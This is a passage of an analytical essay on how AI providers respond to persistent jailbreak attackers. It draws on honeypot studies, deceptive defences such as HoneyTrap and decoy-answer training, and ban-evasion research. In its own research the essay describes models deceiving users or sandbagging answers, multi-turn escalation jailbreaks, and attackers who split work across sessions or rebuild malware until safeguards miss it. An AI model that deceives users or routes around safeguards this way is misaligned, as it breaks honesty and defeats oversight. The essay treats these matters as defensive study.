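Vetterl's explanation is that most of the intruders were programs. After breaking in, a script looks for the symbols of a command prompt, and 609 characters of unexpected text may interfere with this search and make the script disconnect. In the replication, nobody typed anything by hand in 3,619 of the 3,795 sessions (95%). The other 176 came from only 25 internet addresses, too few for a separate analysis.

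A second experiment supports this. Vetterl set up honeypots on 50 addresses at the University of Cambridge and asked visitors to type a digit shown on the screen. Over a year, visitors entered a correct username and password 78,493 times, but they typed the digit correctly only 99 times. Vetterl then invited those 99 visitors to complete a survey, which four opened and none finished.

The design of the Maryland trials favoured programs, since few people would type 150 or more passwords by hand. Attackers may have relied less on scripts in 2011, when the trials began, but Vetterl also cites another honeypot study from that year that recorded 552,333 connection attempts and found only 153 sessions that were probably human.

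### How far a banner resembles an exit

A banner warns the intruder but leaves the session open, so the trials measured whether intruders chose to leave. Because an exit removes that choice, the trials can't show how much evidence defenders lose by forcing someone out, or whether that person comes back. The researchers did cut off every intruder's access after 30 days, but they analyzed only what happened before then.

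The banner more closely resembles the warning that Claude gives before it closes a chat, but the Maryland intruders saw the banner as soon as they got in, whatever they planned to do. Claude gives its warning only after several refusals, so the warning reaches people who have already shown some persistence.

Intruders who broke into a Maryland decoy also had more reason to return, because they had gained a working computer. A user whose chat Claude has closed has little to return for, apart from any groundwork they could recover by branching the conversation. The finding on repeat visits therefore only weakly supports the idea that attackers ignore warnings and come back. It is most relevant to scripted attacks, which Claude's exits probably don't affect.

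The design of the trials may be more useful to AI providers than their results. A provider could randomly assign persistent attackers to receive a warning, a warning after which the model ends the chat, or neither. For a fourth group, the chat could end with a neutral message about a technical limit. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of ending the chat from the effect of telling people why, much as the filler text in the trials separated the effect of the notice's meaning from that of its length.

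Experiments with human attackers suggest that warning them about deception can change their behavior. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes the Tularosa Study, in which more than 130 professional security testers each attacked a test network. Some networks contained decoys, and the researchers told some participants that there might be deception. Decoys and a warning together had the largest effect. Participants given both attacked twice as many decoys, on average, as those given decoys without a warning. Of the participants given both, 25% tried to use stolen passwords or other credentials, compared with 53% of those given neither.

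An earlier case study followed a team of three experts. When the researchers falsely told the team that a network contained decoys, the experts spent a lot of time looking for them and confidently identified some real machines as fakes. When the experts later received the decoy system's user guide, they avoided detection, but only by using slower methods.

So defenders don't always have to keep their monitoring secret for it to work, and a warning can slow skilled people down while defenders can still watch them. But the participants were paid to attack one particular network for a day or two and faced no penalty if someone noticed them. They had no reason to give up or go elsewhere, as a real attacker might after a warning from a chatbot.

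### An intruder who returned after twenty minutes

Leaving an intruder alone doesn't guarantee a continuous record, because intruders also take breaks. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built a decoy storage folder in Amazon's cloud and filled it with fake financial records and passwords. When someone accesses the files, an AI agent investigates and writes an incident report.

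The system first groups the visitor's actions into sessions. Actions belong to the same session if they share a network address, access key, recorded identity and storage folder, with no more than 15 minutes between consecutive actions. Manivannan and Alharthi tested the system with ten scenarios in which they played the intruder, mostly by listing, opening or deleting files in simple sequences. By their own scoring, it reconstructed nine of them completely.

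In the remaining scenario, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then retrieved some. The system treated the two steps as separate incidents. Manivannan and Alharthi write in one place that the agent identified the intruder correctly both times, but elsewhere that the second report lost the link to the original identity. Either way, an analyst would have received two reports with nothing to indicate that they described one operation.

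A longer window would not solve the problem, because the intruder could simply wait longer, and every other report would arrive later. Manivannan and Alharthi propose a second step that compares each finished session with earlier ones that used the same identity or access key. It would give each pair a score:

s = w₁O + w₂e^(−g/H) + w₃Q + w₄R

O measures how many identifying details match, Q whether the two sessions make sense as stages of one attack, and R whether they involved the same files. The gap between the sessions is g, and H is the longest gap the system considers. The weights w₁ to w₄ determine how much each part counts, and the system joins the sessions if the score exceeds a threshold. If H were 24 hours, the time term would be 0.99 after a 20-minute gap and 0.61 after 12 hours, so a pause would lower the score without ruling out a link. Manivannan and Alharthi haven't built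 this step or chosen the weights.

Their test exposes a flaw in one prototype and can't show how often real intruders pause. But the record split in two even though nobody had closed the intruder's session or given any warning. An AI provider that groups messages by time could make the same mistake with a user who takes a break, even if its model never ends a conversation. The proposed scoring could rejoin the sessions of a user who stayed on one account, but not those of an attacker who returned with a new identity and a new key, because it would never compare those sessions.

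## Deceiving an attacker instead of ending the conversation

Defenders who want to keep monitoring a persistent attacker could let the conversation continue and have the model give answers that look useful but aren't. An attacker who thinks they are making progress has little reason to start a new session, so the record of the attack would stay in one conversation. Network defenders do something similar with honeypots, but a chatbot would first have to distinguish attackers from ordinary users.

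### HoneyTrap's four agents

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, divide the work of deception among four agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions:

1. The Threat Interceptor receives the new message and the conversation so far. It scores how suspicious the message is, waits briefly and produces a vague reply. The delay and the vagueness both increase with suspicion.
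2. The Misdirection Controller takes over as the user's intent becomes clearer. It receives the message and a history of the earlier deceptions, and it writes a reply that suggests the jailbreak is about to work while leaving out anything usable.
3. The Forensic Tracker receives the full log and produces a report on the attacker's apparent strategy, stage and goal.
4. The System Harmonizer receives the other agents' output and decides how strongly the system should respond next.

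Messages that seem harmless get ordinary answers. In one demonstration, a conversation drifted towards a prohibited request over three messages, and the estimated probability of malice rose from 9% to 34% and then 55%. By the third message, the system was responding defensively. If that estimate is accurate, 45% of users who score 55% are innocent.

To test HoneyTrap, Li and colleagues built MTJ-Pro, a set of 100 attack conversations and 100 harmless ones, each 3 to 10 turns long. There are seven types of attack, all of which start innocently and escalate. The researchers compared HoneyTrap with four other defences on four models. Judge models scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), with 2 meaning misleading.

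Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap reduced attack success by 68.77% on average, but that average includes comparisons with the weaker defences. Against the strongest rival on each model, they report reductions of 37% to 64%. Since there were exactly 100 attack conversations, readers can calculate the number of successes from the results for each type of attack. These counts, shown in the table, don't quite match the paper's averages, and HoneyTrap's lead on the two GPT models is smaller when calculated from them.

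| Target model | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap | Successful attacks, best rival | Attackers "misled", HoneyTrap | Attackers "misled", best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

A difference of two or three conversations on the GPT models could easily be due to chance. The results for Llama and Gemini are more convincing. All four models dated from 2023 or 2024 and were already old when the paper appeared. Newer models might stop more of these attacks without help.

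Li and colleagues call the share of misled attackers the Mislead Success Rate. Their headline improvement of 118% over the best rival is the figure for GPT-3.5, the highest of their four. The rival defences don't try to mislead anyone, so they are easy to beat on this measure. Judge models also rate whether a reply is misleading, so the measure doesn't show whether a human attacker would believe it.

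Their other new measure, Attack Resource Consumption, is meant to track the resources an attacker uses, mainly tokens. The paper's figures for it are hard to reconcile. The abstract reports an improvement of 149%, the detailed results show 39% to 62% on GPT-3.5 and 57% on GPT-4 after 20 turns, and another passage reports that attackers had to use 19.8 times as many resources. The defender uses resources too, since several agents may process each message. An exchange takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, so even 20 turns would delay an attacker by no more than half a minute.

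On the harmless conversations, models using HoneyTrap averaged 7.1 to 8.4 for helpfulness, apparently out of ten. The main results don't include scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. Eighty of these conversations came from a standard test of tasks such as writing, maths and coding, which would rarely look suspicious.

### Bait questions

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) uses deception mainly to find out what a user wants. For each message, a bait model identifies the topic from 13 sensitive categories, such as malware or violent crime, and decides which of six stages of activity the user seems interested in, from creating something to distributing or regulating it. It then writes a follow-up question that invites the user to go further.

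Meanwhile, the protected model writes its own reply. A filter checks this reply for steps, quantities or other details that would make it usable, and rewrites it without them, keeping it on topic. The user sees the safe reply with the bait question.

The system infers intent from what the user does next. It treats taking the bait, asking for finer detail and using evasive wording as evidence, and a judge model decides whether the user's messages are dangerous. Suppose someone asks how banks detect forged cheques. The reply might describe the methods in general terms and, as bait, offer to discuss which ones fail most often. A forger would probably accept the offer, but a crime novelist or a bank clerk might accept it too.

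Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the bait model and tested the system with a published multi-turn attack. The system stopped 98.05% of the attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the test set contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%.

They also scored the bait itself. The F-score measures how usable the system's output would be for causing harm, from 0 for safe to 1 for a working recipe, and it averaged 0.075. The A-score is 0 if the user clearly follows the bait and 1 if the user ignores or distrusts it, and it averaged 0.082. The researchers combine the two as

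HUS = 2AF / (A + F)

where HUS stands for Honeypot Utility Score. Low values are better on both scales, so a low HUS should indicate good bait. But the formula gives zero whenever either score is zero. A harmless question that every attacker ignores (A = 1, F = 0) would therefore get the best possible result. The A-score is more informative by itself, and it suggests that attackers usually followed the bait in the researchers' simulation. Wu and colleagues describe the paper as a very simple preprint without large-scale measurements.

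### Training models to give unusable answers

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, change the model itself, so that a jailbreak that gets through is more likely to produce something useless. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their aim isn't to lure attackers. Training penalises decoy answers as well as harmful ones, and it also teaches the model to prefer the decoy if it fails to refuse. For each pair of answers to the same request, the preference part of the training minimises

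L = −log σ(β[s(decoy) − s(harmful) − m])

The score s is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer, m is the margin by which the decoy's score should exceed the harmful answer's, β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model is clearly more likely to produce the decoy than the harmful answer.

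The researchers used an uncensored model to write the decoys. A combination of four automated judges flagged 93.3% of the harmful answers and 90.6% of the decoys as harmful. Human raters told them apart much better, giving the harmful answers an average of 3.38 out of 4 for usability and the decoys 1.50.

The training reduced attack success in seven of eight settings, and by about 12 percentage points on average across all eight. In the other setting, which combined Llama 3 with circuit breakers and an adaptive attacker, the success rate rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. Human raters found the answers attackers obtained from Qwen3-8B less usable after the training, and their average rating fell from 1.95 to 0.84 when the model also had circuit breakers. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks dropped by at most about 1.5 points. The training didn't consistently help against a stronger attacker who could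 train directly on usable harmful answers.

These decoys would complicate monitoring because a provider's automated judges would raise an alarm for a decoy almost as often as for a real leak. Staff would know that a jailbreak had got through but not whether anyone had obtained dangerous help. When Simko and colleagues instructed a stronger judge to look for usable detail, it flagged 78.2% of the harmful answers and 36.1% of the decoys. Staff could use such a judge to sort the alarms, but they would still have many decoys to investigate.

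### When the attacker is an AI

A program that automates jailbreaks needs a way to tell whether an attempt has worked. If it relies on a cheap judge like those Simko and colleagues tested, it will often accept a decoy as a success and stop. Attackers who use a stronger judge, or read the answers themselves, will reject more decoys.

Experiments on network attacks have tested whether AI models fall for decoys more generally. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, to 21 models. The models marked what they would attack and what looked like a trap. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), this produced 10,962 decisions, which the researchers compared with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study.

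The models fell for 78.5% of the traps and identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 37% and 44% for the humans. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked that trap 73% of the time. Decoys had reduced the humans' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no significant effect on the models, which tended to attack both the decoys and the real weaknesses. Decoys may therefore be more useful for detecting AI intruders than for distracting them.

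*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt without tools or memory, so the results may not predict what an AI agent would do over a long attack. The article also notes that the results conflict with those of Tracebit, a company that sells deception tools. In Tracebit's replication of the Tularosa Study, telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success.

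An attacker can also prepare for decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that AI attackers correctly identified 19% of honeypots by default and 97% when their instructions explained what to look for.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports on 773 simulated attacks by newer models on a cloud system. Without deception, 70 of 71 attacks achieved at least one objective. With nine kinds of deception combined, only 13 of 70 did, and the average model fees per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. Tracebit also concedes that wasting attackers' time matters less than stopping them, since some have plenty of time and money.

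These results apply only loosely to chatbots. A network intruder has to explore an unfamiliar system and can't easily tell which files are real, while a chatbot's user can often check an answer against other sources.

### Objections to deceiving users

A decoy has to resemble a real answer, so it may contain some real help. Simko and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best decoys for training stay fairly close to the harmful answers they replace, so they aren't the least usable ones. When an attack would otherwise have succeeded, supporters of deception have a good reply, which is that the attacker would have obtained more from the jailbroken model without the decoy. But if the system has already recognised a request as malicious, it could refuse, which gives the attacker no help.

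Attackers can also check an answer by running the code or asking another model. Simko and colleagues see this extra work as a benefit because it makes large-scale misuse harder. The amount of work depends on the type of harm. An attacker can discover in seconds that a program doesn't run, but finding a false step in a laboratory procedure might take weeks. Attackers who catch the model in one lie may distrust everything else it tells them, and they have as much reason to go elsewhere as if it had closed the chat.

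For innocent users, a hidden decoy would be worse than an open refusal. A journalist reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic discloses these switches, so the mistake was only a nuisance. A decoy system that made the same mistake might have given the journalist a deliberately empty or misleading answer with no sign that anything was wrong.

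Wu and colleagues argue that their bait would do little harm to legitimate users, who would see it as just a clarifying question. HoneyTrap starts with vague answers and becomes more deceptive only as suspicion grows. Both designs should limit the harm, but neither team reports a test on people such as security researchers, whose legitimate questions look most like attacks.

A provider's own rules may also forbid deception. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for "high standards of honesty". A passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that when Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make any shortcomings clear "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is Claude's best. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining,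 but it should be a "transparent conscientious objector". HoneyTrap's Misdirection Controller has instructions to do roughly the opposite.

If a separate decoy model took over the conversation, users would still believe they were talking to Claude, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Anthropic could argue that its constitution governs Claude and not the decoy, but that would satisfy only the rule's wording.

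In June 2026, Anthropic tried something milder than a decoy and had to withdraw it. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that gave weaker help to people developing advanced language models. Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

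Critics objected that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Two days after the launch, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic was changing the policy. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

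The public might accept deceiving someone who seeks malware more readily than deceiving people who build language models, most of whom aren't attackers. But the provider would have to identify the malware seekers in secret, and anyone who knew about the practice would have some reason to doubt an unhelpful answer.

### Open alternatives

A model could refuse plainly while the provider silently flags the conversation, as the provider could also do with silent exits. A delayed ban relies on similar secrecy. Silent flagging seems compatible with Anthropic's constitution because Claude wouldn't pretend to help. But a plain refusal gives an attacker little reason to stay, and most users in Kireyev's chat logs sent nothing more in a conversation after a first refusal.

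Providers can also route a suspicious request to a weaker model and tell the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to a Fable model. If the classifiers block a request about offensive cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology and certain work on developing language models. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back.

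Anthropic applies the same principle to Opus 5 and 5.5. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states, "All fallbacks are transparent." Some requests, including attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning, get no answer from any model. Developers who use the API have to set up model switching themselves.

OpenAI has also used routing. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced stronger safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a scheme to give verified security professionals fuller access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote that page, only a test version of its command-line program showed users a notice of the switch, and the company promised notices in its other products within days. Some users may therefore have briefly received answers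 from the weaker model without a notice.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes another open method. An extra check can delay a response, and OpenAI may withhold content it can't provide safely. The company tells users that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules.

Open routing should preserve more of the record than ending the conversation does, because the chat continues and the user still gets answers. An attacker learns from the notice that a classifier has reacted, and Anthropic advises users who switch back to a Fable model that editing the earlier message often helps. This is fair to people flagged by mistake, but it also encourages attackers to test the limit. If they do so in the same conversation, the provider can at least see each attempt in order.

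The weaker model could still give some harmful help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. It also admits that the policy sends legitimate requests to the weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published data on how often attackers stay, switch back or leave after seeing a notice.

Anthropic also has a way to make attacks more expensive without deceiving the attacker. It charges for some requests that it refuses before Claude has written anything, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, language-model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), where Anthropic says its classifiers produce the fewest false positives.

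### What defenders learned from the deception

Li and colleagues designed HoneyTrap's Forensic Tracker to help defenders learn from attacks. Its report labels each message as benign or harmful, names the apparent strategy and describes how the attack developed. But the researchers present the report only as a template with examples, and they don't test whether an analyst would learn anything from it that the transcript wouldn't show. They measured how HoneyTrap performed with different combinations of agents, but never tested the other three agents without the Forensic Tracker, so its contribution to the defence is also unknown.

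Bait questions may be more likely to produce new information, because a user's answer could reveal an intention that the user would never have stated after a refusal. Wu and colleagues' test set contained only attacks, so they couldn't determine whether taking the bait distinguishes an attacker from someone who is merely curious. To find out, they would have had to ask innocent users the same questions and count how many took the bait.

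Decoys in a computer network can reveal an intruder whom nobody had noticed. A deceptive chatbot lacks this advantage because it has to suspect a user before it starts to deceive them. Even in networks, keeping an attacker busy doesn't necessarily reveal who or what is attacking. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind attacks, notes that two recent systems for holding AI agents inside decoys, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, don't identify the model or the software that runs it.

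Deception can also make the record less useful. The attacker may send many more messages than they would have before an exit, but some will respond to the decoy's false answers and may differ from what the attacker would have sent to the real model. If the decoy starts before any attempt has succeeded, defenders may never see which approach would have worked, just as with an early exit.

So far, these chatbot experiments provide evidence that deception can reduce successful attacks and make attackers spend more. To find out whether it also improves monitoring, researchers could send the same attackers to a model that refuses, one that ends the conversation and one that deceives them. They could then train a separate detector on each model's logs and compare how well the detectors catch later attacks on an ordinary model.

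## What account bans and delayed enforcement show

Social networks, online games and discussion sites dealt with persistent attackers long before AI chatbots did. Their staff found that attackers can learn how a system works by changing one detail after each visible block and checking whether they are still blocked. Some sites limit this by hiding or delaying their responses to attacks. Researchers have also measured what people do after a site bans them or closes their community, but no published study appears to have measured what people do after an AI model ends a conversation.

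### Facebook's four phases

Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook defended itself against phishing, spam and fake accounts. In March 2011 the system checked 25 billion user actions a day. The three engineers divided the contest with an attacker into four phases:

1. **Attack.** The attacker is active and Facebook hasn't noticed.
2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier.
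3. **Defend.** The response is working and the attacker hasn't realised it yet.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker has realised and is looking for a way around the response. If the attacker finds one, the cycle starts again.

The attacker has the advantage in the first two phases and the defender in the last two, so Facebook tried to shorten the first two and lengthen the others. To lengthen the third phase, it hid its responses. Suspected phishers could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims couldn't. To lengthen the fourth, it based detection on things that attackers find hard to change. When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, phishers added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then used spam reports and internet addresses as well, which forced phishers to work through networks of hijacked computers.

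Claude's exit leaves no third phase, because the user sees at once that the chat is over. Defenders probably lose little by this, since Claude closes a chat only after several refusals, and by then the user knows that the model has recognised the request. A ban two days after a conversation could reveal more, because it shows the attacker that the provider detected something after the chat had ended.

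A chatbot provider can't hide its response to an attacker the way Facebook did. Facebook could hide a phisher's messages without the phisher noticing, because the phisher couldn't see the victims' screens. But the attacker reads the chatbot's answers directly, so the provider could disguise a refusal only by faking an answer, which has all the drawbacks of decoys. The provider can still hide what it does next, such as flagging the account or checking its later sessions more closely.

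Facebook's software could also test whether a response worked by withholding it from a small group of the affected users and comparing them with the rest. An AI provider could use a similar tool to run the kind of randomised trial of exits that the Maryland experiments suggest.

AI is shortening the fourth phase. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a hacking group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. A program could likewise respond to a closed chat by changing the request and opening another session. Basing detection on what is hard to change becomes more important when an attacker can change everything else automatically.

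### Ban waves and the cost of waiting

When some online game companies detect cheating software, they record the accounts that use it and ban them together days or weeks later, in a ban wave. The delay makes it harder for the software's sellers to work out what exposed it. The company may also catch customers who bought the software during the wait.

Delayed bans hurt honest players, who keep losing to people the company already knows are cheating. If a company detects cheaters at a steady rate and bans them every eight weeks, a cheater keeps playing for an average of four weeks after being detected.

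Stein and colleagues hid Facebook's responses but argued strongly against delaying them, because damage accumulates quickly. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than a 1% rate a day later, when the same attack affects 100,000. In one phishing campaign they describe, the attacker used each newly stolen account to reach more victims, and messages increased steeply before Facebook detected the campaign in the eighth hour. Waiting also makes the defender's training data less relevant, since the attack may have changed by the time a better classifier is ready.

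Delaying a ban, like delaying containment in a computer network, is risky mainly when the attacker is making progress, because a ban can't take back what the model has already provided. Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's contribution to the design. The finished platform ran on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so the ban had no effect on it.

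### Banned Wikipedia editors who returned

After a ban, a person may stop, return to the same service or move somewhere its staff can't see. Staff can't tell from the service's own logs whether someone has stopped, moved or returned unnoticed under a new name.

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studies people who returned to Wikipedia after a ban. Wikipedia keeps records of groups of accounts that its moderators have traced to one person. The researchers searched these groups for cases where someone opened a new account after a ban and moderators later banned that account too. Taking the first case from each group gave them 8,551 pairs of old and new accounts. They compared these with 55,027 banned accounts whose owners had no known second account.

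| Median | Banned, no known return | Banned, later returned | New account of those who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time active | 4 hours | 18 days | 3 days 12 hours |
| Number of edits | 3 | 15 | 6 |

The median gap between the first ban and the new account was about 4 days and 20 hours, but the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. Most of the new accounts were banned sooner than the old ones had been, but 31.8% lasted longer.

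The people who returned had been less blatant from the start. They swore less, and three annotators found one or two inappropriate usernames in a sample of 100, compared with seven to nine among the accounts with no known return. If chatbot users behave similarly, people whose open abuse triggers an exit may be less likely to come back than the polite, patient ones who seldom trigger it. But blatant vandals may have returned undetected, and moderators may look harder for linked accounts when someone has caused trouble for weeks.

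Those who returned often kept the same aim. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of edited pages, their old and new accounts overlapped by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.0001 for accounts that the researchers had paired for comparison. The new accounts that outlasted the old ones had more distinctive usernames and cut back on swearing, but they overlapped slightly more with the old accounts in the pages they edited than the other new accounts did. An AI provider might therefore recognise a returning attacker more reliably by the help they want than by their wording or tone, although a common aim, such as writing malware, doesn't identify a single person.

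Software could use these similarities to identify returning users. After a returning user's new account had made three edits, a simple classifier could distinguish it from ordinary new accounts with an AUC of 0.85. A program given a returning account and a list of candidates usually ranked the right earlier account first or close to it. An attacker's few messages to a chatbot may contain less identifying information, since a Wikipedia edit also records which page the person cared about.

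The gap of almost five days is relevant to how long an exit should leave a marker on an account. If returns were this slow, a marker that expired after a day would miss more than half of them. People probably return to a chatbot much faster after an exit, because they don't need a new account, but some may stay away for months.

None of this shows how many banned people return. The study includes only returns that moderators caught, and Niverthi and colleagues cite a statistic from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of people who evade bans. The people who are never caught may be more skilful, so evaders as a whole could be harder to recognise than the 8,551 in the study.

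### Closing a Reddit community but leaving the accounts

Reddit sometimes closes a community, or subreddit, without banning everyone who used it. This resembles an AI model ending a conversation in that the place where the behaviour happened is gone, but people can carry on elsewhere under the same account. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was devoted to racism against Black Americans. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, could follow the members afterwards because many of their accounts stayed in use.

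They took everyone who had posted at least five times in either community. They matched each person with a user of related communities that had stayed open who had a similar account age, reputation score and number of posts. The matched users show how many people would probably have left anyway.

| Group | Users | Stopped posting | Account later deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
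| Matched users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Matched users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

The closures seem to have driven some people off Reddit, but most stayed. Those who stayed posted about as much as their matched counterparts, and far less hatefully than before. The gap in hate speech between members and matched users shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown, measured with a list of hate terms that the researchers had checked by hand. With a broader, automatically generated list, it shrank by 82% and 59%. The communities that former members moved to didn't become significantly more hateful.

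The researchers built both lists from the vocabulary of the closed communities, so the lists could have missed new slang. Some people who deleted their accounts may have returned under other names. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but acknowledged that it may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

This is only partly encouraging for exits. The members of r/fatpeoplehate lost an audience that no other community on Reddit quite matched. Some of them set up replacements, but Reddit closed these too, or they died out within weeks. Someone who wants malware from a chatbot doesn't need an audience, and can open a new chat that works as well as the old one apart from the lost context. An exit would be more like the Reddit closures if the provider also treated the next session differently.

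The study does show the value of leaving accounts in place, which let the researchers compare each person's behaviour before and after the closure. If Reddit had banned all 25,000 or so members, the researchers would first have had to find their new accounts, as Wikipedia's moderators did. An AI provider that closes chats but keeps accounts open can also see whether people change their behaviour, and it has far more information about them than Reddit's public posts provided.

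### Communities that moved to their own sites

Two other Reddit communities moved to their own websites, outside Reddit's control. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) compared r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a community of self-described "involuntary celibates", with the sites that replaced them. They collected about six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. To estimate the move's effect, they fitted a trend line to each period, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move, and measured the jump between the two lines.

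Daily posts fell by about 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the Incels one, and the number of active users also fell sharply. The remaining users posted more on average because the people who moved had already been heavier posters. Those whom the researchers could match by username across the two sites typically posted less after the move than before it.

A community can become more toxic even as it shrinks. In the Trump community, software rated a larger share of posts mentioning favourite targets, such as Democrats, as toxic. That share rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase over its earlier average. The Incels community showed no significant change in toxicity.

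Reddit quarantined the Trump community in June 2019, hiding it from search results and showing visitors a warning. Its moderators then built a backup site and advertised it to members. Eight months later, when Reddit stopped most users from posting, members could move there. This suggests that advance warning can help an organised group move. A lone chatbot user doesn't need that help because several competing models are available, and Claude's warning gives them at most a few messages in which to copy anything useful from the chat.

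Both communities moved to public websites, where Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could still count posts. If the members had scattered into private channels, for example on Telegram, studying them would have been much harder, both technically and ethically. AI providers routinely have this problem. When someone leaves Claude for a model running on their own computer, Anthropic can see only that the account is inactive.

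*When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021), another study of Reddit bans, points out that most earlier work covered only one or two communities, often chosen because they were notorious. Many of those studies also measured the average change across users and didn't examine why some people reacted differently from others. Averages are of limited use for judging conversation exits because providers are mainly concerned with the small number of people who don't give up.

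### Bans by AI companies

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Earlier editions of the page list 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). The latest figure is almost eight times the previous one, and Anthropic doesn't explain the increase on the page.

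These totals aren't a count of attackers, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic's separate analysis of cyber misuse covered only 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026, identified by its automated safeguards and investigators. The totals also count bans rather than people, so someone who returns five times and is caught each time adds five more bans.

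Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. An innocent user who is banned by mistake loses the whole account until they win an appeal, so a provider needs much stronger evidence to close an account than its model needs to end a chat.

The totals also leave out what happened before and after each ban. The September threat report gives some of that history for individual operations. In one, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake political news. The person's software requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic banned the accounts and wrote that it expected the person to create new ones, so it built detectors for the operation's characteristic behaviour. It didn't report whether the person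 came back.

The outcome was clearer when OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because that person came back. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own service, and Anthropic's investigation found a Kenyan operation using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator moved to Claude because of OpenAI's bans or had used both services all along. Without the tip, Anthropic might have seen only a new customer requesting many tweets.

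A malware developer in Iran seems to have changed tactics without losing access to Claude. The developer used free accounts spread across 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't mention Claude ending any of these chats, so refusals alone may be enough to push a determined attacker into new sessions. Critics fear that letting models end conversations will have the same effect. However, this developer may have planned to divide the work from the beginning.

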